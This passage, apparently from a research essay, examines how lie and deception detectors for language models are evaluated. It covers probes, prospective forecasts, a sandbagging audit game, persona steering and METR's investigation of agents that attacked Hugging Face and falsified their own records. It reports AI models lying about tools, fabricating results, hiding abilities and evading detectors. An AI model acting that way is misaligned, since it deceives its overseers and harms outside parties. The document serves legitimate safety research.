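Random labelling errors cannot explain much of the failure in Hopkins and colleagues' study. If a share *e* of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 1 − *e*. The score of 0.95 on trained kinds therefore allows for at most about 5% random errors, unless the detector had memorised them. Errors that follow a rule could explain more of the failure. If the labels counted nearly every agreement with a mistaken user as a lie, a detector could learn that rule, score well on sycophancy and fail elsewhere. The prompted Qwen model's near-perfect score suggests that the labels had something in common that a reader could recognise, although Qwen and GPT-5 may share a mistaken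 idea of what counts as a lie.

The training method more likely explains the failures in some of the probe studies. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the eight earlier probes they tested differ mainly in their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the choice of data can determine whether a probe succeeds. Probes trained on sycophantic lies in Llama 3.3 70B failed on five other types of true and false statement. Another probe, trained on lies told where the model expects a false answer, did far worse than chance on them, at about 0.28. Yet a single probe trained on every type did well on all of them.

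That result shows that one direction in the activations can separate all of these labels. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents lying, because the combined probe was trained on every type of lie and might have blended several shortcuts. Al Zami and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama 3.3 70B, testing probes on each dataset after training them on all the others. The average AUROC was 0.915, excluding the dataset of denied knowledge. More varied training therefore seems to have helped probes on unseen datasets, although it did not help on Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma models.

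An AUROC far below 0.5 is also evidence against the detector more than against the presence of a signal in the activations. If the activations contained no information about the label, the AUROC should be about 0.5. A score of 0.12 becomes 0.88 when the ranking is reversed, so the activations did contain information about the label, but the probe ranked the cases in the wrong direction. EleutherAI saw such reversals in all five probes that it tested on unfamiliar data. Reversing the ranking would not make these probes usable, because nobody would know when to do it without labels for the new cases.

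Whether a probe succeeds can also depend on which layer it reads. On questions where a model gives a wrong answer to avoid helping with something harmful, Moustafa and colleagues' simplest probe scored 0.64 about a fifth of the way through the network and 0.31 about two-thirds of the way through.

Probes for different types of deception may also share only part of what they detect. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception and found that the probe made for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only eight cases. For some types, such as hoaxes and forgery, many of the probes did well. The overlap could depend on how developers trained the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred much better between sycophancy and other types of falsehood in base models than after developers had trained those models as chat assistants.

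### Prediction and overfitting

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober ask why a successful prediction should count for more than an equally good fit to known data. They imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data first and then builds a theory that fits them. Annie may have overfitted, shaping her theory to accidents of the sample. Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she did not overfit.

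On this account, prediction has no special value of its own. If Annie can show that she guarded against overfitting in some other way, Penny loses her advantage. One such safeguard is a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

*estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters*

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the data it was built from. A model with 12 adjustable parameters and a log-likelihood of −45 fits that data better than one with two parameters and a log-likelihood of −50. Subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives an estimate of how well the model will fit new data. These estimates are −57 and −52, so the simpler model should predict better.

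A probe can have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training transcripts, so it can easily overfit, and its held-out accuracy matters a great deal. But Akaike's formula assumes that new data come from the same process as the old, and a random split has the same limit. A shortcut that works throughout a catalogue also works on the held-out transcripts. The detector that recognised only the environment had therefore not overfitted to accidents of the training sample, and its 90% accuracy reflected genuine prediction.

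Held-out success therefore favours one theory over another only if the other predicts a worse result on the test cases. The detector must also not have been adjusted to those cases, which is difficult to guarantee when researchers use a test set many times. EleutherAI's two researchers tried about 290 versions of their detectors during the contest and raised their balanced accuracy on the public leaderboard from 0.71 to 0.89 in three weeks. Over that time, their position moved from close to Penny's to closer to Annie's. They recognised the danger and assembled 28 other collections of transcripts to check whether their gains carried over.

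Al Zami and colleagues' work gives an example of a test against a specific rival explanation. They computed a "persona direction", the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On three of the four models, this direction ranked lies across *Liars' Bench* better than probes trained on a single dataset did. The result seems to support a general signal of deception, but a rival explanation is that, at least for denied knowledge, the direction follows the wording of the reply. Of Llama's 139 lies in the denied-knowledge dataset, 125 were denials, and a detector that only looked for denials would have an AUROC of 0.916.

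To distinguish the two explanations, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. If the persona direction followed only the wording, it should no longer separate the lies from the honest replies, and on Llama and Qwen it did no better than random directions. On Mistral, one version of it did better than random.

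Another test used a direction built from the model's knowledge, without any lies the model had written. The direction was the difference in activations between 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, with the same denials added after each. It separated lies from identical honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Wording cannot explain the successes. They support the view that the activations record whether the model knows the answer, which is part of what makes a denial a lie. These results do not show whether the denial is strategic or conditioned.

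## Prospective evaluation

In a prospective evaluation, researchers fix the detector and the predictions before the test cases arise. This prevents knowledge of the cases from shaping the theory, the detector or the choice of test, which can happen in a held-out test because the cases already exist when researchers finish the detector. Prospective evaluation has five steps.

1. Freeze the detector, including its threshold and any prompts.
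2. Write down what each rival theory predicts about the new cases, and how probable that result is under each theory.
3. Wait for new cases.
4. Have people who do not know the detector's scores label the cases, including some that the detector did not flag.
5. Compare the labels with the scores and with the predictions.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes claims to have run tests that it never ran, and only some users can see a log of every test. If the agent lies strategically, it should make fewer false claims to users who can check. If the claim is a phrase it has learned to put at the end of a task, access to the log should make little difference.

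Before any new cases arrive, the researchers predict that false claims will be at least twice as common in settings without a log as in settings with one. They give this a probability of 0.60 under the strategic theory and 0.15 under the conditioned theory, which allows for the difference because training could have taught the agent a different habit for each setting. If the prediction comes true, the odds on the strategic theory rise by a factor of 4, and belief in it rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If the prediction fails, belief falls to 0.32. Because both probabilities are on record, nobody can later argue that the conditioned theory implied the difference all along.

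The detector might find every false claim even if this prediction failed, so its accuracy is a separate result.

### Old data split by date

An easier substitute is to test on the newest part of an existing collection. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* (Ghosh, Oak and Plon, 2017) compared 25 tools that predict whether a genetic variant is harmful. Because REVEL, one of the best, was trained on variants available up to October 2015, the paper repeated the comparison on variants released between October 2015 and December 2016 in ClinVar, a public database of variant classifications, and on an even newer set.

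Splitting the data by date makes it unlikely that a tool had seen its test cases in training. But Ghosh and colleagues already had the labels when they chose the dates, the tools and the measure of success. There is no sign that they made these choices to favour anyone, but the design could not have prevented them from doing so. A date split also does not restrict the theorist. Someone who proposes a theory in 2017 can draw on everything that happened in 2016, even if the detector's training data stop in 2015.

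### New variants in the CAGI challenge

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a series of community challenges in genetics, came much closer to the full procedure. Teams had until October 2021 to submit scores for every missense variant that changing a single DNA letter can produce, so they could not know which ones would be used to test them. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues then tested the scores on variants that ClinVar or a second database, HGMD, had newly classified by April 2023 (*Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, 2025).

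The organisers removed every variant that ClinVar, HGMD or a third database had already classified by around the deadline. They also removed any variant in the same codon (the three DNA letters that specify one amino acid) as one of these, because one variant's label could reveal the other's. This left 6,103 harmful and 4,353 harmless variants. The organisers hid the teams' identities until the analysis was over.

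Only 12 of the 60 predictors in the comparison were challenge entries. Most of the others came out before the deadline. A few came out afterward and qualified because their developers had not trained them on later labels, so for these the test is more like a date split than a prospective evaluation.

The best predictors had an AUROC of 0.92. Rastogi and colleagues also tested a baseline that gave every variant in a gene the same score, based only on the gene's older labels, and it reached 0.74. Testing on new cases did not remove the shortcut of recognising the gene, because imbalances in the databases' older labels carried over into the new ones.

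Rastogi and colleagues also warn of the loop that Mahmood and colleagues discussed, in which the tools influence the labels used to test them. Newer clinical recommendations give some tools' scores more weight as evidence than older ones did. A variant that ClinVar listed as "of uncertain significance" in 2021 could enter the test once a laboratory had settled on a classification, and a tool's score might have swayed that decision.

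Even a small influence on how laboratories classify variants can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a tool is right about 80% of variants, and laboratories copy its prediction for a random 20% of new variants and classify the rest correctly. The tool will appear to be right about 84% of the new variants (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A tool that only guesses, and is right half the time, would appear to be right 60% of the time.

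Choosing labels on which several laboratories agree may not reduce circularity. Nearly all the predictors did better on the 47 variants with more than one submitter and no conflict, and some were perfect. Rastogi and colleagues say that these labels may be more accurate or more circular, and that 47 variants are too few to tell. They ask databases to record the evidence behind each classification, so that later analysts could exclude variants whose classification relied partly on a predictor. AI developers could do the same by recording whether a reviewer had seen a detector's score before labelling a transcript.

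### A sealed test for lie detectors

The contest that EleutherAI entered in July 2026 used part of this procedure. According to the organisers' page, Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams made the datasets in advance, and the organisers rank entries by average AUROC on hidden test sets. *Red Team*, the call for dataset makers from Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, asked for kinds of lie that *Liars' Bench* did not cover and told the makers to keep their data private until the contest ended.

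The test data existed before the detectors were finished, so this was a sealed held-out test, not a prospective one. It still guards against tuning to the test data, which the public leaderboard could not do because teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes. The leaderboard was also a poor guide to difficulty, since the organisers' baseline judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 on one of the leaderboard's two datasets and scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other.

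EleutherAI found that two submissions could differ by only a few thousandths on the leaderboard but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the leaderboard, scoring about 0.97 against 0.945. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers had announced the results on the hidden data, which could reverse that ranking.

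Even a perfect score on the hidden data would be weak evidence that a detector identifies intent to deceive, because the contest counts any known falsehood as a lie. In one of EleutherAI's examples, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The final answer counts as a lie even though the model has already told the user the truth.

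The hidden data could test a narrower theory, suggested by EleutherAI's experiment with identical denials, that LLM judges guess what a model knows from what they know themselves. The call for datasets distinguishes lies about the world from lies about the model, such as its abilities or its private state. If judges depend on their own knowledge, they should do well on lies about the world and much worse on lies about the model, at least where the transcript does not reveal the truth. If they detect signs of lying in the reply, the two scores should be similar. Anyone could publish these predictions before the results come out.

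### Forecasts of deployment failures

OpenAI has applied most of the procedure to a model in public use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply from each and had a newer model, GPT-5.4, write a replacement. A grader built on GPT-5 counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, and these counts served as forecasts. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader counted the same behaviours in about 700,000 real conversations.

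Replayed conversations look less like tests than written scenarios do. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. A model may behave differently when it treats its situation as a test, so cases taken from real conversations are better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

The rates below are per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

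| Behaviour | Older model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive, because the rate had tripled. The last is too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a fall when the rate rose. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts did not beat assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were closer for 11 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer for eight. That is encouraging, although nobody can know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

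OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. According to the paper it summarizes, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The later forecasts were therefore blind to the results but did not precede the events.

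The team learned of two errors after seeing the outcomes. One was a mistyped rate for the older model, 74 instead of 267.7, and the other was in a rival forecasting method based on difficult prompts. Both had made OpenAI's method look better. Before the corrections, it had beaten the rival on eight of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.006. Afterwards, it beat the rival on six, with a p-value of 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. Because they had registered the original figures, readers can see how much the corrections changed. The forecasts from before the release had not shown a significant advantage over either alternative.

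Because the same grader produces both counts, a match between them tests the simulation but not the labels. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will miss about half in both the replayed and the real conversations, and the forecast will still look accurate. The fabrication category can similarly miss cases, because it counts only those where the model's written reasoning indicates that the information is untrue.

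The results also do not favour any theory of why GPT-5.4 lies about its tools. The forecast came from running the same model on similar conversations, so the strategic and conditioned theories both imply that it should be about right. To test the theories, the researchers would have had to forecast something on which they disagree, such as how often the model lies to users who can see the tool's output.

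Williams and colleagues separated forecast errors caused by faults in the simulation from those caused by changes in what users ask. To do this, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with what had happened. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that without the simulation faults, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

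They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing any of them would stay below 5%. The audit found none. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for this is one retrospective success, on calculator hacking in an earlier model. An audit that could detect only familiar kinds of failure would also have found nothing new.

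Few outsiders can repeat this work because the best evidence is private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally cannot see. Williams and colleagues tried substituting a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. For now, the developer usually makes the forecasts, labels the outcomes and reports the score.

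### Results that experts did not expect

We can also learn what a theory predicts by asking people before they know the outcome. Betley and colleagues did this for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Before publication, they showed other researchers a list that mixed their real results with other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. Those surveyed found the real results very surprising.

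The survey was blind but not prospective, because it took place after the experiment. It suggests that the ideas researchers held at the time gave the result a low probability, so the result counts somewhat against those ideas. The survey does not support any particular explanation of emergent misalignment, since the explanations were developed later, when the result was known. Ratings of surprise are also hard to convert into a likelihood ratio, which would have been possible if the survey had asked for a probability under each named theory.

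Later work provides a basis for real forecasts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Researchers could publish such predictions for a model that nobody has fine-tuned yet. They would also have to fix the judge and the scoring threshold in advance, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that results are sensitive to both. It also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, so a forecast of particular behaviours would be a stricter test of a theory than a forecast of one overall rate.

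### A motive inferred afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them in a test of hacking skills. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal its answer keys.

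The best evidence for this motive is that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Stolen answers would have been of little use to them, so this evidence is much more likely if they were after the scorer than if they were after the answers. An explanation found afterwards can therefore have real support if the record contains something that would be unlikely under a rival explanation.

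The investigators still formed and checked their explanation on the same record, which omitted a small part of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified some of its own record, though only on a small scale. There was so much to read that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

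The event was far from a confirmed prediction, as shown by the title of one investigator's personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The result would have been stronger evidence if someone had written in June that agents given impossible tasks would target the scorer even when they already had the answers.

The explanation can still be used to predict future incidents. Agents that hold a correct answer should join such an effort if they expect a check on how they got it, and lose interest if they expect none. Agents that want answer keys should stop once they have an answer, whether or not they expect a check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would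 reliably address its causes. A developer that says its fixes would do so is making a claim about its next model, and could publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before training that model.

### When reviewers see only the flags

Labeling new cases properly takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. OpenAI's summary says that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a million of them. The chance is about 10%. Even if failures were a thousand times more common, a million transcripts would contain only about 100. A detector that caught 80% of those and flagged 1% of the normal transcripts would flag about 10,000 transcripts, of which only 80 would be failures.

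| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts contain a real failure. Reading them all would take 840 hours at five minutes each, so a team has good reason to read only those. If it does, the catalogue will contain the 80 failures that the detector flagged and none of the 20 that it missed, and the detector's hit rate on the catalogue will be 100%. The hit rate would also be 100% if the detector had missed 2,000 failures, so it is not evidence for or against any claim about how many failures the detector catches (its likelihood ratio is 1).

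A detector's catalogue of failures can seem to confirm a theory because of how the detector works. Suppose a detector reads the model's written reasoning and catches 80 of 100 failures. The 80 it catches all involve an openly stated plan, and the 20 it misses do not. Every failure in the catalogue then fits the theory that models plan their failures in writing. If the number of failures without a stated plan later rises from 20 to 200 and the detector misses them all, the catalogue will look the same, but the true hit rate will fall from 80% to 29%. Retraining the detector on the catalogue would only make it better at finding failures with a written plan.

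Reviewers' mistakes can add to the problem. They know the detector flagged every transcript they read, which may incline them to see a failure. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add 100 false entries to the 80 real ones, so more than half of the catalogue is detector errors. Mixing in unflagged transcripts without saying which are which would remove that cue.

A small random sample of the unflagged transcripts is not enough to measure the hit rate. A sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including any of the 20 missed failures. If reviewers found none, the 95% upper limit would still be almost 3,000 missed failures, which would put the hit rate below 3%. Reviewers would have to read about 138,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20.

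Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for it, a method that Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures in their forecasts. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed failures are among the 10,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of these, they should find about three failures. Each represents five, which gives an estimate of 15. Reviewers have a 96% chance of finding at least one, and the reading takes about a fifth of the work of reading the flags. But this works only if the missed failures have fairly high scores. If the detector scores a silent failure as normal, this method makes it no easier to find, and reviewers would need something else, such as users' complaints or a detector that does not read the model's reasoning.

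## Blind, adversarial and intervention tests

Registering predictions in advance does not help much if the people who hold a theory also choose the faults and the test cases. They can let someone else choose them. They can also change the alleged cause and check whether the failure changes with it.

### A blind audit of sandbagging

In a blind audit, one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing where it is. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran one at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The fault was sandbagging, which here means hiding an ability during a test.

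A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that it still had the ability. The blue team knew they were looking for sandbagging, but not which models did it or how the red team had trained them.

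The blind audit in Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) inspired the game. Taylor and colleagues added decoys by letting the red team give normal models odd but harmless habits that might attract suspicion. The last two columns show how strongly the blue team believed each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team made | First phase | Second phase |
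|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only, with odd wording | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal, with the same odd wording | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. They judged only one model correctly, and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and they judged two correctly.

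The first result gives no sign that the methods worked, but it does not show that they were worse than guessing either, because coin flips would get at most one of five right 19% of the time. The blue team probably overstated their confidence, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if they were at least 90% confident.

Some of the blue team's mistakes came from what they expected to see. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team had the same small model as a trusted reference, but they expected the test models to be more capable, so they were suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An LLM agent that read Baobab's transcripts suggested that Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test might be an attempt to look neither weak nor strong, though the reference model had scored only 30%. Anyone who expects sabotage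 can find a reason to suspect almost any score. The blue team could learn that these suspicions were wrong because another team knew the answers.

The most useful method was training a model on one correct solution to a test and measuring how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which changed the blue team's verdict. But Baobab, which had no hidden ability, also gained 10 points on the science test. After the game, the researchers found that this training raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. A large gain is not a reliable measure of how much ability was hidden.

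Even a perfect result would have shown only that the blue team could find the kind of faults the red team had built. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have given the models "behavioural reflexes" without any understanding that they were underperforming. Supporters of both the strategic and the conditioned theories accept that developers can train a reflex into a model, so detecting one favours neither theory.

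An audit could help decide between the theories if supporters of each planted their own fault. One red team could train the reflex directly. Another could give a model a reason to underperform and let it work out when and how. Taylor and colleagues suggest trying this with synthetic documents. If a detector caught the second model but not the first, that would be stronger evidence that it detects strategy.

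### Separating intent from wording

In an adversarial test, someone who doubts a theory chooses cases on which it disagrees with a rival. Suppose one researcher thinks a probe detects intent to deceive, and another thinks it detects wording that sounds deceptive. They can settle this by varying intent and wording independently. In this example, a car seller answers a buyer who does not know the state of the brakes.

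| | Wording that sounds deceptive | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive (the seller knows the brakes are worn) | "Would I lie to you? The brakes are fine." | "The brakes are fine." |
| No intent to deceive (the seller knows the brakes are sound) | "Would I lie to you? The brakes are fine." | "The brakes are fine." |

Both researchers expect a high score for the shifty-sounding lie and a low score for the plain truth, so only the other two cells can distinguish their views. An intent detector should score the plain lie higher than the shifty-sounding truth, and a wording detector should do the reverse. The average scores below are invented.

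| Case | Intent detector | Wording detector | Mixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifty-sounding lie | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Plain lie | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Shifty-sounding truth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Plain truth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The effect of intent is the average score for the two lies minus the average for the two truths. For the mixed detector, this is (0.95 + 0.60)/2 − (0.45 + 0.05)/2, or 0.525. The effect of wording is (0.95 + 0.45)/2 − (0.60 + 0.05)/2, or 0.375, so the mixed detector responds to both. A researcher who tested only shifty-sounding lies and plain truths would find no difference between the three detectors.

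A large failure catalogue can have the same weakness. If 90% of its deceptive transcripts sound deceptive and 90% of its honest ones do not, a detector that responds only to wording has an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC falls to 0.50 if the catalogue has equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts and half of each sound deceptive. It falls to 0 if every deceptive transcript sounds honest and every honest one sounds deceptive.

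The sandbagging game is a rough version of this design. The blue team trained probes in much the same way as Natarajan and colleagues, on ready-made statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar had a fault but no suspicious wording that the blue team could find. The probes still gave it high scores, and the scores were higher without the password than with it, even after allowing for whether its answers were correct. Baobab had no fault, but it overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and these habits also produced high probe scores. Oak had both the fault and the habits, but its probes did not score it higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

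The probes therefore seem to respond to wording as well as to something connected with Cedar's fault. The comparison is imperfect because Baobab and Cedar came from different original models. Double negatives also don't sound especially deceptive. And if Cedar's fault is a reflex, its high scores are not evidence of intent.

In the car-seller design, every case with intent to deceive is also a known falsehood, so a detector of known falsehoods would produce the same scores as an intent detector. To tell them apart, researchers could add a seller who misleads the buyer with a true statement ("Nobody has complained about the brakes") and one who jokingly says "The brakes are fine" to a colleague who has read the inspection report. They would also need evidence from outside the detector that the model intends to deceive in the cases labelled as intentional deception.

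### Changing what the listener knows

Smith and colleagues propose looking for that evidence with counterfactual tests, which put the model in closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe. Strategic lies should become rarer when they can no longer affect the listener, while a learned response should continue as long as its cue is present. The table applies these tests to a model that has been telling buyers the worn brakes are fine.

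| Added to the prompt | If the lie is strategic | If the lie is a learned response | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer has read the inspection report | Far fewer lies | Little change | The buyer has read the sales brochure |
| A mechanic will check the brakes before the buyer pays | Fewer lies | Little change | A mechanic will check the radio before the buyer pays |
| The buyer has already paid and cannot return the car | Fewer lies | Little change | The buyer has already paid for parking |

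The control sentences are needed because any addition to the prompt might disrupt a habit. Suppose the model lies in 80% of the original conversations, 20% of those where the buyer has read the report, and 75% of those where the buyer has read the brochure. The buyer's knowledge then explains most of the drop from 80% to 20%. If the rate is instead 20% with either sentence, the model may lie less whenever the prompt mentions a document.

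The added sentence could also change the model's own beliefs or lead it to role-play, both problems that Smith and colleagues found in existing scenarios. A model playing a dishonest seller might drop the lie once the buyer has read the report, because the lie would no longer fit the scene. So these tests are better at separating strategic deception from conditioned deception than at separating it from role-play.

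The evidence is more convincing when a model's actions contradict its statements, which Smith and colleagues compare to catching someone red-handed. If an agent tells a buyer that a car's brakes are fine but won't let the dealer's own staff drive it, its actions show that it believes the brakes are unsafe. A model that only holds conversations gives fewer chances to observe such contradictions.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that requires no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, so each should win half the time. The researchers then give one player a lie detector. If that player wins 60 of the next 100 games, the detector has probably helped, because luck alone would produce 60 or more wins only about 3% of the time. But in a game such as Werewolf, a player's role largely determines whether lying is useful, so a detector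 that only recognised the role would help too. Testing the detector on several games would reduce this problem. The test also does not show whether the lies were strategic, because detecting reflexive lies could win games as well.

### What a surviving detector has shown

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting in San Francisco where about 25 AI researchers discussed how to evaluate deception detectors. One group ranked around 30 possible tests. Their favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and the other team monitors and questions it. They gave low ratings to tests using simple instructed lies or sycophancy, which they considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

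The participants also voted on principles for research on these methods, and five emerged as essential:

1. Explain how anyone knows whether the model is lying.
2. State the assumptions that the method depends on.
3. Test whether the method works on data unlike its training data.
4. Specify what the method is supposed to detect, such as deceptive intent or known falsehoods.
5. Specify the kinds of input used in the tests, such as prompted or unprompted deception.

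They rated another principle, documenting what a method actually measures, as desirable but not essential, partly because it is difficult. For anyone who wants to support a theory, this principle matters at least as much as the five above. A researcher can satisfy the fourth principle by naming intent as the target and still build a detector that picks up wording instead.

The participants were least willing to require tests of how well a detector works under optimisation pressure. Nine of 16 voted to drop this principle, and several argued that it was a separate research question. Optimising a model against a detector can produce a model that evades the detector without becoming honest. One discussion group recommended naming the attack that a detector has withstood instead of reporting a pass or fail.

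If a detector survives an attack, that shows it is robust to the attack, but it doesn't show what causes the behaviour it detects. Suppose a red team takes lies that a model was instructed to tell and rewords them in every way they can think of, and a probe still detects the lies. This counts against the view that the probe detects wording. But a probe that detected obedience to the instruction would also survive, because the rewording would leave the instruction in place.

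### Steering a persona feature

An intervention tests a causal theory more directly. If something inside the model causes a failure, adding it should make the failure more likely and removing it should make it less likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues had produced by training GPT-4o on insecure code, and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect.

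Their theory is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character is more likely to give bad advice. The character then also influences answers on unrelated subjects. They looked for it in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder that broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features.
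2. They compared each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after training on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o's activations while it answered the questions. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They interpreted the ten features by looking at the texts that activated them most.

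The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code. This is better causal evidence than Mahmoud and colleagues had for their backdoor direction, which had a clear effect only when they added it.

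However, the same questions were used to choose the features and to measure the effect of steering in the main test. A search through 1,000 features will also tend to find some that work. If one arbitrary feature in 100 could push a model into malicious answers, the search would find about ten.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both stages of their method used the test questions. When they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100 features. They did not try selecting features by steering without using the test questions, and say they do not know how well that would work. However, they measured the effects of steering on a broader set of questions, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the original 44.

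Later researchers have tried to avoid the selection problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed, so the directions could not have been fitted to the misbehaviour. It also compared their effects with those of matched random directions, to test whether the effects were specific to the persona directions.

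*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered three smaller open models in both directions. It used the steering strength that gave the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, much as Wang and colleagues had. Choosing the strength by its result tends to exaggerate the effect, so a fair comparison would also use the best strength for random directions.

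Steering shows that a feature can influence misbehaviour, but people chose the name "persona" by interpreting example texts. A feature for malicious writing in general might have the same effects. The persona reading has some separate support, because the feature activates strongly on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to adopt a character. Mentions of a persona, such as a "bad boy persona", also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers.

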